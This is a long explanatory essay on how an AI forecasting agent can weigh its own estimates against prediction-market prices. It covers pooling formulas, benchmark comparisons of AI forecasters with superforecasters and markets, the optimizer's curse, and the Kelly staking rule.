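*Inadequate Equilibria* and Lewis's essay both concern how much to trust the people behind a consensus, but the parts of a consensus deserve different treatment. *Ingroup Deference* points out that a price combines the traders' information with their priors, weighted by wealth. The information is useful to anyone, but it is less clear why an onlooker should adopt a blend of strangers' priors. *Ingroup Deference* gives the example of two people about to bet because their priors differ. If lightning kills one of them before the bet, an onlooker has no obvious reason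 to want to take the dead person's side of it, whichever of them died.

It then gives an example in which knowing the history of an opinion changes how much to learn from it. Half the population starts out giving an event a probability of 1/3, and the other half gives it 1/2. One person does research that has a 10% chance of justifying an increase of 1/6, a 10% chance of justifying a decrease of 1/6, and an 80% chance of showing nothing. She then announces an estimate of 1/2. A listener who doesn't know where she started will think she most likely began at 1/2 and learned nothing, so he raises his own estimate by only 1/54, about two percentage points. A listener who knows she started at 1/3 can tell that her research justified an increase, so he raises his by the full 1/6, about 17 points.

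An agent can often look up the same kind of history for a market price. If a contract has traded at 55 cents since it opened, the price may mostly reflect what traders assumed at the start. If it traded at 40 cents until a few well-informed people began buying and raised it to 55, the agent can learn more from the current price.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

The formula at the start of this section is a linear pool, which averages the probabilities. A log-odds pool averages the logarithms of the odds instead. The agent's odds are 7/3 and the market's are 11/9. At equal weight, averaging the logarithms is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root, which gives odds of about 1.69, or a probability of 62.8%.

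| Own weight | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 58.0% | 58.2% |
| 0.33 | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| 0.50 | 62.5% | 62.8% |

The choice of formula hardly matters here but matters a great deal for rare events. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, the linear pool gives 25.5% and the log-odds pool gives 9.1%. The log-odds pool is more sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.1%, which is useful if the forecaster has good evidence for such a low number. But it also lets one careless forecaster decide the result, since a forecast of exactly 0% makes the pooled estimate 0% whatever the others think.

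Another advantage of the log-odds pool is that the agent gets the same result whether it combines the two estimates before or after updating them on new evidence. Suppose both sides learn a fact that is twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. With the log-odds pool, the agent gets 77.2% in either order. With the linear pool, it gets 76.9% if it combines the estimates first and 76.7% if it updates them first.

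Some forecasters also push the average away from 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The researchers found that language models give estimates too close to 50%, such as 60% when the true probability is 85%. The system therefore combines several runs and multiplies the log-odds of the result by √3 (about 1.73). On one set of 498 questions, a correction of this kind improved the average Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108.

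Applying the same correction to the average of 70% and 55% would give about 71%, which is higher than either estimate. That could be right if both sides were hedging or had separate evidence. But Alur and colleagues designed the correction for runs of a language model. Traders have less reason to hedge, because a trader who treats every chance as closer to 50% than it is loses money.

### Setting the weight from past errors

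If the agent has a record of its errors and the market's, it can calculate the own weight that would have worked best. Let a be the typical size of the agent's errors, m the typical size of the market's, and r the error correlation. J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published the following formula in 1969:

w = (m² − r·a·m) / (a² + m² − 2r·a·m)

Suppose the agent's estimates are typically off by 20 percentage points and the market's by 10, with neither erring systematically in one direction.

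| Error correlation | Own weight | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 58.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 56.9% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 55.0% |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 51.3% |

An agent whose errors are twice as large as the market's still deserves some weight if their errors are unrelated, but none if the correlation between them is 0.5. Above 0.5, the best weight is negative. The agent and the market then tend to be wrong in the same direction, with the agent further off, so moving the market price away from the agent's estimate brings it closer to the truth. Few people would trust a negative weight in practice, since a small error in measuring the correlation could produce one. If the agent and the market are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5 at any correlation below 1, as in the equal weight view.

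Nobody observes an event's true probability, so the agent has to measure errors against outcomes. The formula then takes a more convenient form. If A is the agent's average Brier score, M is the market's, and D is the average squared difference between their forecasts, then

w = 1/2 − (A − M) / (2D)

A less accurate agent therefore deserves some weight only if its Brier score exceeds the market's by less than D. An agent that nearly always agrees with the price has a small D, so it deserves no weight if it is even slightly less accurate. Large disagreements help only if they are right often enough. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared language models with prices on the prediction market Manifold on each model's training cutoff date. The models' Brier scores were 1.61 to 2.64 times as high as the market's, and the average of the models was still less accurate than the market. An agent with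 twice the market's Brier score deserves some weight only if D is larger than the market's score.

### Counting the same filing twice

Any fixed weight can be badly wrong if the agent doesn't know what evidence the price reflects. The agent started from a 40% chance, or odds of 2/3, and the filing multiplied those odds by 3.5. If the traders also started from 40%, their evidence must have multiplied the odds by about 1.83 to reach 55%, or odds of 11/9.

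If the traders never saw the filing, their evidence is separate from the agent's, and the agent should use both. The odds are then 2/3 × 3.5 × 1.83, or about 4.28, so the final estimate is 81%. This is higher than either estimate alone, just as Abigail and Benjamin became more confident when they had seen different coin flips.

If the traders have read the filing, the price already includes it. The filing alone would have raised their estimate to 70%, so the rest of what they know must count against the event. An agent with no other evidence should adopt their estimate of 55%. If it multiplies the odds by 3.5 anyway, it counts the filing twice and gets 81%, which is 26 points too high.

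The equal-weight answer of 62.5% is a compromise between these two cases, and it is correct if the agent, having seen the price, thinks there is about a 71% chance that the traders have read the filing. A five-minute check of whether the price moved on the day of the filing could therefore improve the estimate more than any refinement of the pooling formula.

An agent can also count evidence twice without looking at a market. If it reads about the filing in two news stories and treats each as a new fact, its estimate goes from 40% to 89%. To prevent this, *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), a test of forecasting agents on prediction-market questions, merges near-duplicate articles before showing them to the models.

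### Mixing AI forecasts with market prices

Bridgewater's system provides the best evidence that an AI forecaster less accurate than a market can still improve on it. Several agents research and forecast each question separately, then a supervisor agent looks for disagreements among them and runs further searches to settle them. On a public benchmark of 498 questions, the system's Brier score was 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the typical answer of expert human forecasters, but the difference was not statistically significant.

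Alur and colleagues then tried harder questions from 322 contracts on politics, economics and technology, each with a trading volume of at least 5,000. They asked the system for forecasts on five dates per contract, 1,610 in all, without showing it the market price. The market did better than the system, but the mixture of the two that would have had the lowest Brier score gave the system a weight of 0.33 and beat the market. Those scores and weights imply that the system and the market typically differed by about 21 percentage points.

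Tao and colleagues tested models on 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026, giving them search results that the researchers had saved while the questions were still open. Every model was less accurate than the market, and combining the models' forecasts with the market price gave less accurate forecasts than the price alone.

| Test | AI alone | Market alone | Mixture | Weight on AI |
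|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, 1,610 harder forecasts | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
| Alur and colleagues, 76 easier questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 |
| Tao and colleagues, equal mixture | – | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.50 |
| Tao and colleagues, mostly market | – | 0.176 | 0.179 | 0.20 |

Bridgewater's result is less certain than it would be with 1,610 independent forecasts, because the five forecasts for each contract share one outcome. The 95% confidence interval for the system's weight ran from 0.12 to 0.47. In the example, that range gives a final estimate between 56.8% and 62.1%, and the central value gives 60%.

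The weight also varied greatly with the questions. On the 76 easier ones, the same system's estimate received a weight of 0.87, and adding the market price made the forecast slightly less accurate. The weight therefore reflects how an agent compares with a particular market on a particular kind of question. A weight based on thinly traded contracts could be far too high for a contract on the next interest-rate decision.

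In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets*, Halldórsson (2026) found the same fragility. Polymarket's prices beat the language models at every level of trading and with every prompting method. A regression that combined the models' forecasts with the prices matched the market in some cases but failed to generalize under realistic conditions. Weights fitted to a few hundred questions partly reflect luck. Economists have long noticed that a simple average often beats weights fitted to past data.

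Research effort may explain why Bridgewater's results differ from those of Tao and colleagues. Bridgewater's agents chose their own searches and followed up on what they found, while the agents in *ForecastGym* read a fixed set of results. In the cases where a model trailed the market by the most, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the model had missed as to information it had misread. Changing the search service altered a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. An agent that disagrees with a market price after a quick search should first suspect that it missed something.

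An agent could also skip the formula, read the price along with the news and form a single estimate. On the 76 easier questions, showing Bridgewater's system the price improved its score from 0.085 to 0.075 in one comparison. But the agent then has no estimate independent of the price, and models can use the price badly. Alur and colleagues note that the best AI forecaster in an earlier study had the price in its instructions and scored 0.109 on these questions. It would have done better, at 0.096, by repeating the price.

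Language models were also poor at weighing other forecasts by reading them. When Alur and colleagues gave a model ten forecasts with their reasoning and asked for a better one, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a simple average, with a Brier score of 0.117 against 0.114. The supervisor, which searched for the facts in dispute and changed the average only when it was highly confident in the correction, did better than the average, at 0.113.

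### When others can check the reasons

Finding a disputed fact can settle part of a disagreement without anyone deciding whom to trust. In October 2026, AI systems settled a much larger disagreement this way by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999.

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each one. A setting of the switches satisfies a rule if at least one of the three is in its named position, and the puzzle is to determine whether any setting satisfies every rule. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so the work always grows exponentially.

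Experts widely believed this. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, had listed his reasons in a draft post about two years earlier, which he published after the refutation as *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One reason was that many people had looked for a faster method and failed. For the more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that 3-SAT has no reasonably fast method, he also had a theorem connecting the problem to thousands of others. He wished he had a similar theorem for the Exponential Time Hypothesis but doubted that one was possible. The consensus therefore relied heavily on failed attempts, and researchers who have learned the same techniques tend to fail in the same places.

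*predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) describes an anniversary volume in which the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published numerical estimates for several open problems. He gave P ≠ NP 80%, which was unusually cautious. Since the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies P ≠ NP, anyone who shares that estimate must give the hypothesis at most 80%. In Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), Fortnow called the 20% left for P = NP nearly 20 points too high, and argued that people who expected a surprise were picking out a few past upsets and ignoring the many theorems that had turned out as expected.

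Suppose that in early October an AI agent had told an expert it was 95% sure the hypothesis was false, and the expert had put the probability that it was false at 20%. If they had given both estimates equal weight, each would have moved to 57.5%. A modest agent would have moved to about 20%, and a steadfast one would have stayed at 95%. None of these three approaches would have let the agent show that its answer was right.

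On October 26, OpenAI published a method for 3-SAT that takes fewer steps than the Exponential Time Hypothesis allows, and a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found it, and it also has a Lean version. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". By then, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs.

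Fortnow did not need to know how often OpenAI's models had been right before, or whether they were his peers, because a correct proof would be correct even if the model had been wrong about its last hundred conjectures. He didn't need to find the reasoning persuasive, either. Impagliazzo called the first version he received completely unreadable, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), and the outside experts prepared a clearer one before publication. According to Anthropic's page, humans understood only some parts of its paper.

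A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone still has to read the formal statement at the top to check that the proof establishes what people think it does. This takes far less work than checking the whole argument. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's.

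Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow added that the result gives nothing new for finding the shortest route through a list of cities, and that many claims researchers had derived from the hypothesis could still be true. An agent that plans delivery routes should therefore accept that the experts were wrong about the hypothesis and keep planning routes as before.

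Nobody can prove that the contract at 55 cents has a 70% chance of paying out, but the agent can give its user the filing, the date it appeared and the list of 100 past cases behind the ratio of 3.5. The user can check all of these without trusting the agent. Whether the traders know something else is still a matter of judgment.

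## How AI forecasts compare with markets and expert forecasters

An agent that gives an event a 70% chance when the market price is 55 cents needs to know whether its estimates are usually more accurate than market prices. Most 2026 news about AI forecasters is instead about whether they predict as well as the best human experts. A system can do that and still be useless for deciding when to disagree with a market.

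If a panel of experts and a market both average a Brier score of 0.10 over several hundred questions, an agent that repeats the market price will also score 0.10. It matches the experts but has no edge over the market, and it has no reason to trade because its forecasts never differ from the price. If the experts instead score 0.08 and the market still scores 0.10, an agent that scores 0.09 is less accurate than the experts but more accurate than the market.

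### Parity with superforecasters

ForecastBench continually compares AI forecasters with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions concern data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that the leading AI systems have probably caught up.

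The institute compared each leading system with the superforecasters' median forecast and calculated a p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before concluding that two forecasters differ. A high p-value can mean that the two are equally accurate or that the data are too noisy to tell them apart.

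Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions alone. The institute considered this result especially important because market questions often require judgment about one-off events, whereas looking things up helps with questions about data series. In early results, 17 AI submissions were ahead of the superforecasters on the data questions.

The institute cautioned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It also cautioned that the margins of error overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

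Good Judgment rejected the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result, but others can check most of its objections. The human forecasts came from individuals who worked largely alone in July 2024 and rarely updated their estimates, while the AI systems kept improving. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their estimates. Some of the "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, look much like data questions.

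Good Judgment's most important objection is that models could copy the market price. ForecastBench includes the current price in its market questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A model could get that result by repeating the price with small changes.

The company also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. The system's explanations cited market-based trackers as a main source. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, the market stood in the low 90s, and the AI dipped below 90%. The cut happened, and Good Judgment treats the superforecasters' higher forecast as a sign of superior judgment, but one meeting is very little evidence. When the event happens, a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.0064 on the Brier score. If there had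 been no cut, the 100% forecast would have scored 1.00, the worst possible.

### Does anyone beat the price?

*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), used ForecastBench's own data to compare its entries with the market. The analysis covered 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market price, and none was significantly more accurate.

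The correction matters because some forecasters will beat any benchmark by luck. With the test Dominus used, an entry with no edge has a 2.5% chance of appearing to have one. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the price, so about two would appear to have an edge even if none of them had one. Exactly two entries appeared to have an edge, Cassi's system (0.022) and the superforecaster median (0.017).

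Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. Without it, their p-values are 0.004 and 0.017. The argument is strong for the superforecasters, because ForecastBench included them from the start as its human standard. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled out its system for doing well on the same leaderboard. The superforecasters' result, however, is based on only 57 resolved market questions.

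The test compared the 442 entries with a newer market price than the one they received, although Dominus describes them as losing to the price they received. Forecasters saw a price from ten days before their answers were due, and the test used the price on the due date. The newer prices were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so some entries lost to prices that reflected information they may not have had, although entrants with search tools could have looked up a later price. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 did no better than repeating the older price would have. The other 69 did better, but this count doesn't account for luck.

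ForecastBench also runs a set of simpler models on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. The scores below come from its index for market questions, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Index score |
|---|---|
| Simple models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| Simple models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price in the question | 70.9 |
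| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Seeing the market price raised the simple models' scores by about 16 points, but they would have scored even higher by submitting the price unchanged. An operator who saw only that such a model scored 68 might think it had forecasting skill, even though its adjustments made the forecast slightly worse than the price itself.

Dominus's analysis is compatible with the institute's result. Cassi's system may forecast as well as the superforecasters, and both may do slightly better than market prices, but the evidence for the second claim is much weaker.

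The November 2026 US Senate elections provide more evidence that experts can forecast more accurately than a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races on the day before the vote. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101 (lower is better). The Alaska race was still undecided, and these scores assumed a Democratic win. A Republican win would have widened the gap.

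However, 16 races on one night count as far fewer than 16 independent tests. In Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a chance about 10 percentage points higher than Polymarket did, and all three Democrats won. A single correct view that Democrats would do better than expected could explain all three results, and if that view had been wrong, it would have led to errors in several states at once.

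### The latest Metaculus results

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids relying on old human forecasts by asking professional forecasters new questions each season. It hides their answers from the AI systems so the systems can't copy them. Wilson published the latest comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, on December 1, 2026.

The bots' score is 100 × ln(b/c), where b is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and c is the probability the professionals gave to it. A negative score means the professionals did better.

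| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave a 70% probability to the outcome that occurred, the bots typically gave it about 57%. With a score of −0.26, the bots would typically have given it 69.8%. The summer difference had a p-value of 0.935, so it provides no evidence that either team was better.

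Each of the two teams combined ten forecasters. In the individual ranking, human professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. An operator who runs one bot should therefore not assume that it performs like the team. Adding more bots to the team did not help. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because the weaker ones made the combined forecast worse.

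Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete against any human who wants to enter. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reported that on August 20, with the summer tournament still running, a bot was in the lead and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches. He works with Preseen, a company whose bot came third in the spring tournament.

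In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) concluded in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. ForecastBench and Metaculus both provide good evidence that AI forecasters equal top humans, but there is less evidence that they beat them, since the professionals finished the summer season very slightly ahead. The Metaculus comparisons do not test whether the bots or the professionals are more accurate than a market price.

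### Four models at the World Cup

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four AI models against betting odds on all 104 matches of the men's football tournament. The models made their forecasts about a day before each kickoff, so the results could not have been in their training data. They searched the web, gave probabilities for a win by either team or a draw, and could bet up to $100 of virtual money per match. Ding and colleagues settled the bets at real bookmakers' odds, using the score after 90 minutes.

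With three possible outcomes, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors for all three. Someone who gave each outcome a one-third chance would score 0.667.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Return on all bets | Share of bets against the favorite | Return on those bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 0.4688 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | −18.1% | 58% | −24% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | +10.3% | 5% | +33% |
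| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.4729 | +8.0% | 36% | −14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | +3.7% | 14% | −12% |

No model beat the market, but the best one trailed it by only 0.0017, which is far too little to show that the market was better. The models performed about as well as the market mainly because their forecasts were so similar to it. Each model's estimates of the first-listed team's chance of winning correlated with the odds at 0.97 to 0.99. All four models gave the same outcome the highest probability in 92% of matches. In the rest, only one model differed from the others, and the odds were nearly even. The models' disagreements therefore look more like small numerical differences than signs that one model had information the others lacked.

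Grok made 33% on its five bets against the market, although Ding and colleagues write that such bets lost money for all four models. Grok won only two of the five and would probably have lost money with one fewer win, so the profit isn't evidence of skill. Claude, ChatGPT and Grok also had slightly better Brier scores than the market in the 32 knockout matches, although Ding and colleagues write that the market led in both stages of the tournament. The best of the three scored 0.425, against the market's 0.431. The study used bookmakers' opening odds for those matches, and the models may have seen later odds online, which could explain such a small lead.

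The betting returns are even harder to interpret, because favorites did unusually well. Favorites whose odds implied about a 48% chance of winning won 62% of the time, and those at about 62% won 78% of the time. Betting $100 on the favorite in every match would have made $1,041, a 10% return, without any forecasting. Grok made almost the same return, 10.3%, and placed 95% of its bets on the favorite. Claude bet against the favorite most often and lost the most. With more upsets, the models' ranking could easily have been different.

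Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) found much the same thing in *WORLDCUP ARENA*, another study of the same tournament. They asked six models for a single prediction on each match. The models were right 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 64.4% for always choosing the bookmaker's favorite, and they sided with the favorite in 86% to 90% of matches. Their accuracy depended on how one-sided a match was. They got 86.5% of predictions right in the round of 32 but only one of twelve in the two semifinals, even though their background files were richest by then. Both studies used the same 104 matches, so they share a run of successful favorites and do not count as independent confirmation.

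### How many questions an edge needs

On a single question, an agent's Brier score can easily differ from the market's by more than 0.1 in either direction. That is far more than any realistic edge, which is why so many of these results are inconclusive. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, worked out how many resolved questions are enough. If b is the market price, p the agent's estimate and q the true chance, the number is approximately

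n = 6.2 × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)² / edge²

The 6.2 comes from two common standards, a 5% risk of reporting an edge when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The rest of the numerator is the variance of the score difference on one question. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assumed true probabilities near 50% and a typical disagreement of 15 percentage points, as in the example. The last column below shows what each edge would mean in that example.

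| Edge in Brier score | Resolved questions needed | How often events must happen when the agent says 70% and the market 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 348 | 69.2% |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 65.8% |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 64.2% |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of questions needed to demonstrate it. An edge of 0.02 is close to the most this agent could have, because even if 70% were the correct probability every time, its edge would be 0.0225. If its 70% events happen 66% of the time, it still has a real and useful edge, but demonstrating it will take nearly 1,400 questions, or almost four years at one resolved question a day.

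Small disagreements take even longer to test. Suppose an agent's probabilities differ from the price by 5 percentage points each time and are always exactly right. Its edge is 0.0025, and it needs about 2,500 questions to test that edge. An agent that never departs from the price can't learn anything about its edge.

These counts apply only if the questions are independent. Twenty contracts on the same election might provide little more information than one, and repeated forecasts of one contract share a single outcome, as they did in Bridgewater's test. The agent should therefore count separate events rather than forecasts. Recording estimates without betting on them takes little effort, so the agent can build up this record before any money is at stake.

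Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also ran a live test of five models on about 350 Polymarket questions from January to April 2026. Three models were ahead of the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of those leads was statistically significant. Confirming the largest lead would take more than 5,500 questions.

### The largest disagreements are mostly noise

An agent scans many markets and trades where it disagrees with them most, so the estimates it acts on are worse than its typical ones.

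Suppose the prices in 1,000 markets are all exactly right, and an agent's estimates scatter around them with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the agent buys the 20 contracts that look most underpriced, it will overestimate their chances by about 12 points on average. For example, it might put the chance at 67% for a contract that costs 55 cents. If it instead picks the 20 largest disagreements in either direction, the average error is about 13 points. Because none of the contracts is mispriced, the agent loses the fee on each trade, on average.

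Scanning more markets makes the agent's picks look better without improving them. If it scans 10,000 such markets, the 20 best-looking purchases appear underpriced by about 16 points.

When someone chooses the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate is too high on average, even if the estimates as a whole are unbiased. An option can rank highest because it is good or because its value was overestimated, and choosing the highest estimate selects for both. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006.

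Their remedy is to move each estimate toward what a sensible person would have expected before doing the analysis, and to move noisier estimates further. For an agent facing a market, the natural starting point is the price, and the weight the agent gives its own estimate determines how far that estimate moves toward the price. The next table uses Bates and Granger's formula to set that weight, assuming the agent's errors are unrelated to the market's. The agent is typically off by 5 points and buys the 20 contracts out of 1,000 that look most underpriced.

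| Typical error in the market's prices | Average apparent mispricing of the 20 picks | Own weight | Average real mispricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 12.1 points | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 points | 13.0 points | 0.14 | 1.8 points |
| 5 points | 17.1 points | 0.50 | 8.6 points |

The apparent mispricing is large in all three cases, so a large one is weak evidence that the agent has found anything. In the middle row, the agent has a real advantage of only 1.8 points on its picks, which fees or the gap between buying and selling prices could erase.

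A fixed weight may still give the agent's forecast too much influence. The agent will make larger errors on some questions, for example when it misreads a contract's settlement rules, and those questions will be overrepresented among its largest disagreements with the market. It should therefore keep a separate score for the trades it would have made, because a good average across all 1,000 markets does not show that it did well on the 20 it picked.

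### Stories of large profits

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes meeting one founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another whose company was beating the stock market by 25%. He believes both founders, though he notes that the stock-market result could be luck.

The same selection affects these stories, because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it at a conference. Suppose a fund's return relative to the market typically varies by 15 percentage points a year. Even with no skill, about one in twenty funds will then beat the market by at least 25 points in a given year.

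The Kalshi story is harder to explain by luck. If prices are fair, betting leaves a person's expected wealth unchanged, so no strategy has more than a 35 in 2,000,000 chance, or about 1 in 57,000, of turning $35 into $2 million. But Kalshi's prices are not always fair, and a trader can profit without forecasting better than the market, as market makers there do. A full list of the system's trades, including the losing ones, would help separate forecasting skill from other ways of making money.

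The founder also told Alexander that he could not repeat the result because Kalshi had only so much easy money, his AI had already taken it, and rivals with similar systems were now competing with him. If the story is true, it is good evidence that some prices were badly wrong, but poor evidence that a new agent would find them wrong today.

### Where an edge is most plausible

An agent has the most room to improve on a price when the price is near 50%. If a contract trades at 97 cents and the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.0009, so even a perfect forecast could hardly do better. Dominus grouped ForecastBench's forecasts by how far the price was from 50%. Relative to the price, the average entry did 0.035 better in the group closest to 50% than in the group farthest from it. Among the 90 strongest entries, the difference was only 0.013. Half of the benchmark's market questions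 had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where an agent has little to gain by disagreeing.

AI systems may also have an advantage in small, neglected markets. Astral Codex Ten points out that a skilled person may need hours to find and analyze a mispriced contract, and can then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. That may not be worth a professional's time, but an AI system can check hundreds of markets a week. Low trading volume still limits what it can earn.

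AI systems also have an advantage when the answer depends on reading a lot of public material. According to de Neufville, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Few human forecasters would do that work, though they could. Preseen's bot also beat every human in a Metaculus finance tournament, and AI systems overtook superforecasters on ForecastBench's data questions before overtaking them on its market questions.

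Nechepurenko and Shuvalov found a similar pattern on Polymarket. Four of the five models did better than the market price on cryptocurrency questions, where news arrives constantly, and none did better on geopolitics. The best cryptocurrency result was an edge of 0.0148 over roughly 84 questions. By their formula, detecting an edge that size takes about 635 questions, and picking the best of five models in the best of six categories also favors lucky results. The pattern is a reasonable guide to where an agent should test itself first, but it does not justify giving the agent's own forecasts more weight on cryptocurrency questions.

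A contract priced at 55 cents whose outcome depends on obscure regulatory filings fits this description fairly well. There is plenty of data on the next interest-rate decision, but a contract on that decision does not fit because many well-funded traders study the same figures.

Success on ordinary questions may not carry over to unusual ones. Alexander lists conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock-market crash, as an open problem. He also asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI with cryptographic checks on data centers, a goal his own movement supports. They gave it 1% and 2.2%. He kept his more hopeful view because, he argued, such questions are unlike those on which these systems had done well. He admitted that it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time they contradicted his view.

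## How much to stake: the Kelly rule and its failures

An agent that decides to buy the 55-cent contract still has to choose how much of its money to stake. Staking too little forgoes profit, but staking too much can lose nearly everything even when the agent's estimates are right. In 1956 John L. Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, worked out which stake makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. His answer, the Kelly rule, assumes that the bettor knows the true probability of each event, which forecasters rarely do.

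### Deriving the rule

Suppose an agent has one dollar and can buy contracts that cost q dollars each. Each contract pays one dollar if an event happens, and the agent believes the event has probability p. If the agent stakes a share f of its wealth, it gets f/q contracts. It ends with 1 − f + f/q dollars if the event happens and 1 − f if it does not.

Gains and losses multiply from one bet to the next. An agent that gains 50% and then loses 50% has 75 cents left of each dollar. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so over many bets wealth grows at the average logarithm of the two outcomes:

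g(f) = p ln(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Growth peaks where the slope of this function is zero, which happens when p(1 − q)(1 − f) = (1 − p)(q + f(1 − q)). Solving for f gives the Kelly stake:

f = (p − q) / (1 − q)

If the agent's belief p is 70% and the price q is 55 cents, the Kelly stake is (p − q)/(1 − q) = 0.15/0.45, or one third of its bankroll. An agent with $1,000 spends $333 on 606 contracts and ends with about $1,273 if it wins or $667 if it loses. If p is below q, the agent bets on "no" instead, and the stake is (q − p)/q.

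The $1,273 is $1,000 × 0.70/0.55, and the $667 is $1,000 × 0.30/0.45. Each bet multiplies a Kelly bettor's wealth by the probability she gave the actual outcome, divided by the probability the market gave it. Her wealth therefore grows in the long run only if her forecasts have a better logarithmic score than the market's.

### What an error costs

Suppose the true chance is 60%. The contract is still underpriced at 55 cents, and the agent's $333 stake earns an average profit of about $30. But the agent's wealth shrinks by an average of about 1.7% per bet in log terms, because it staked three times the Kelly amount, which is one ninth of its wealth when the chance is 60%.

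| Share of wealth staked | Growth per bet if the true chance is 70% | If it is 60% | If it is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (twice the Kelly stake) | −2.5% | −17.8% | −25.5% |
| 33% (full Kelly at 70%) | +4.7% | −1.7% | −5.0% |
| 17% (half) | +3.5% | +0.4% | −1.2% |
| 11% (one third) | +2.6% | +0.5% | −0.5% |

Bets can make a profit on average while usually shrinking an agent's wealth, because a few lucky sequences earn enormous sums. After 100 such bets, each with a true 60% chance of winning, an initial $1,000 becomes almost $20,000 on average. But an agent that wins exactly 60 of the 100 ends with $174.

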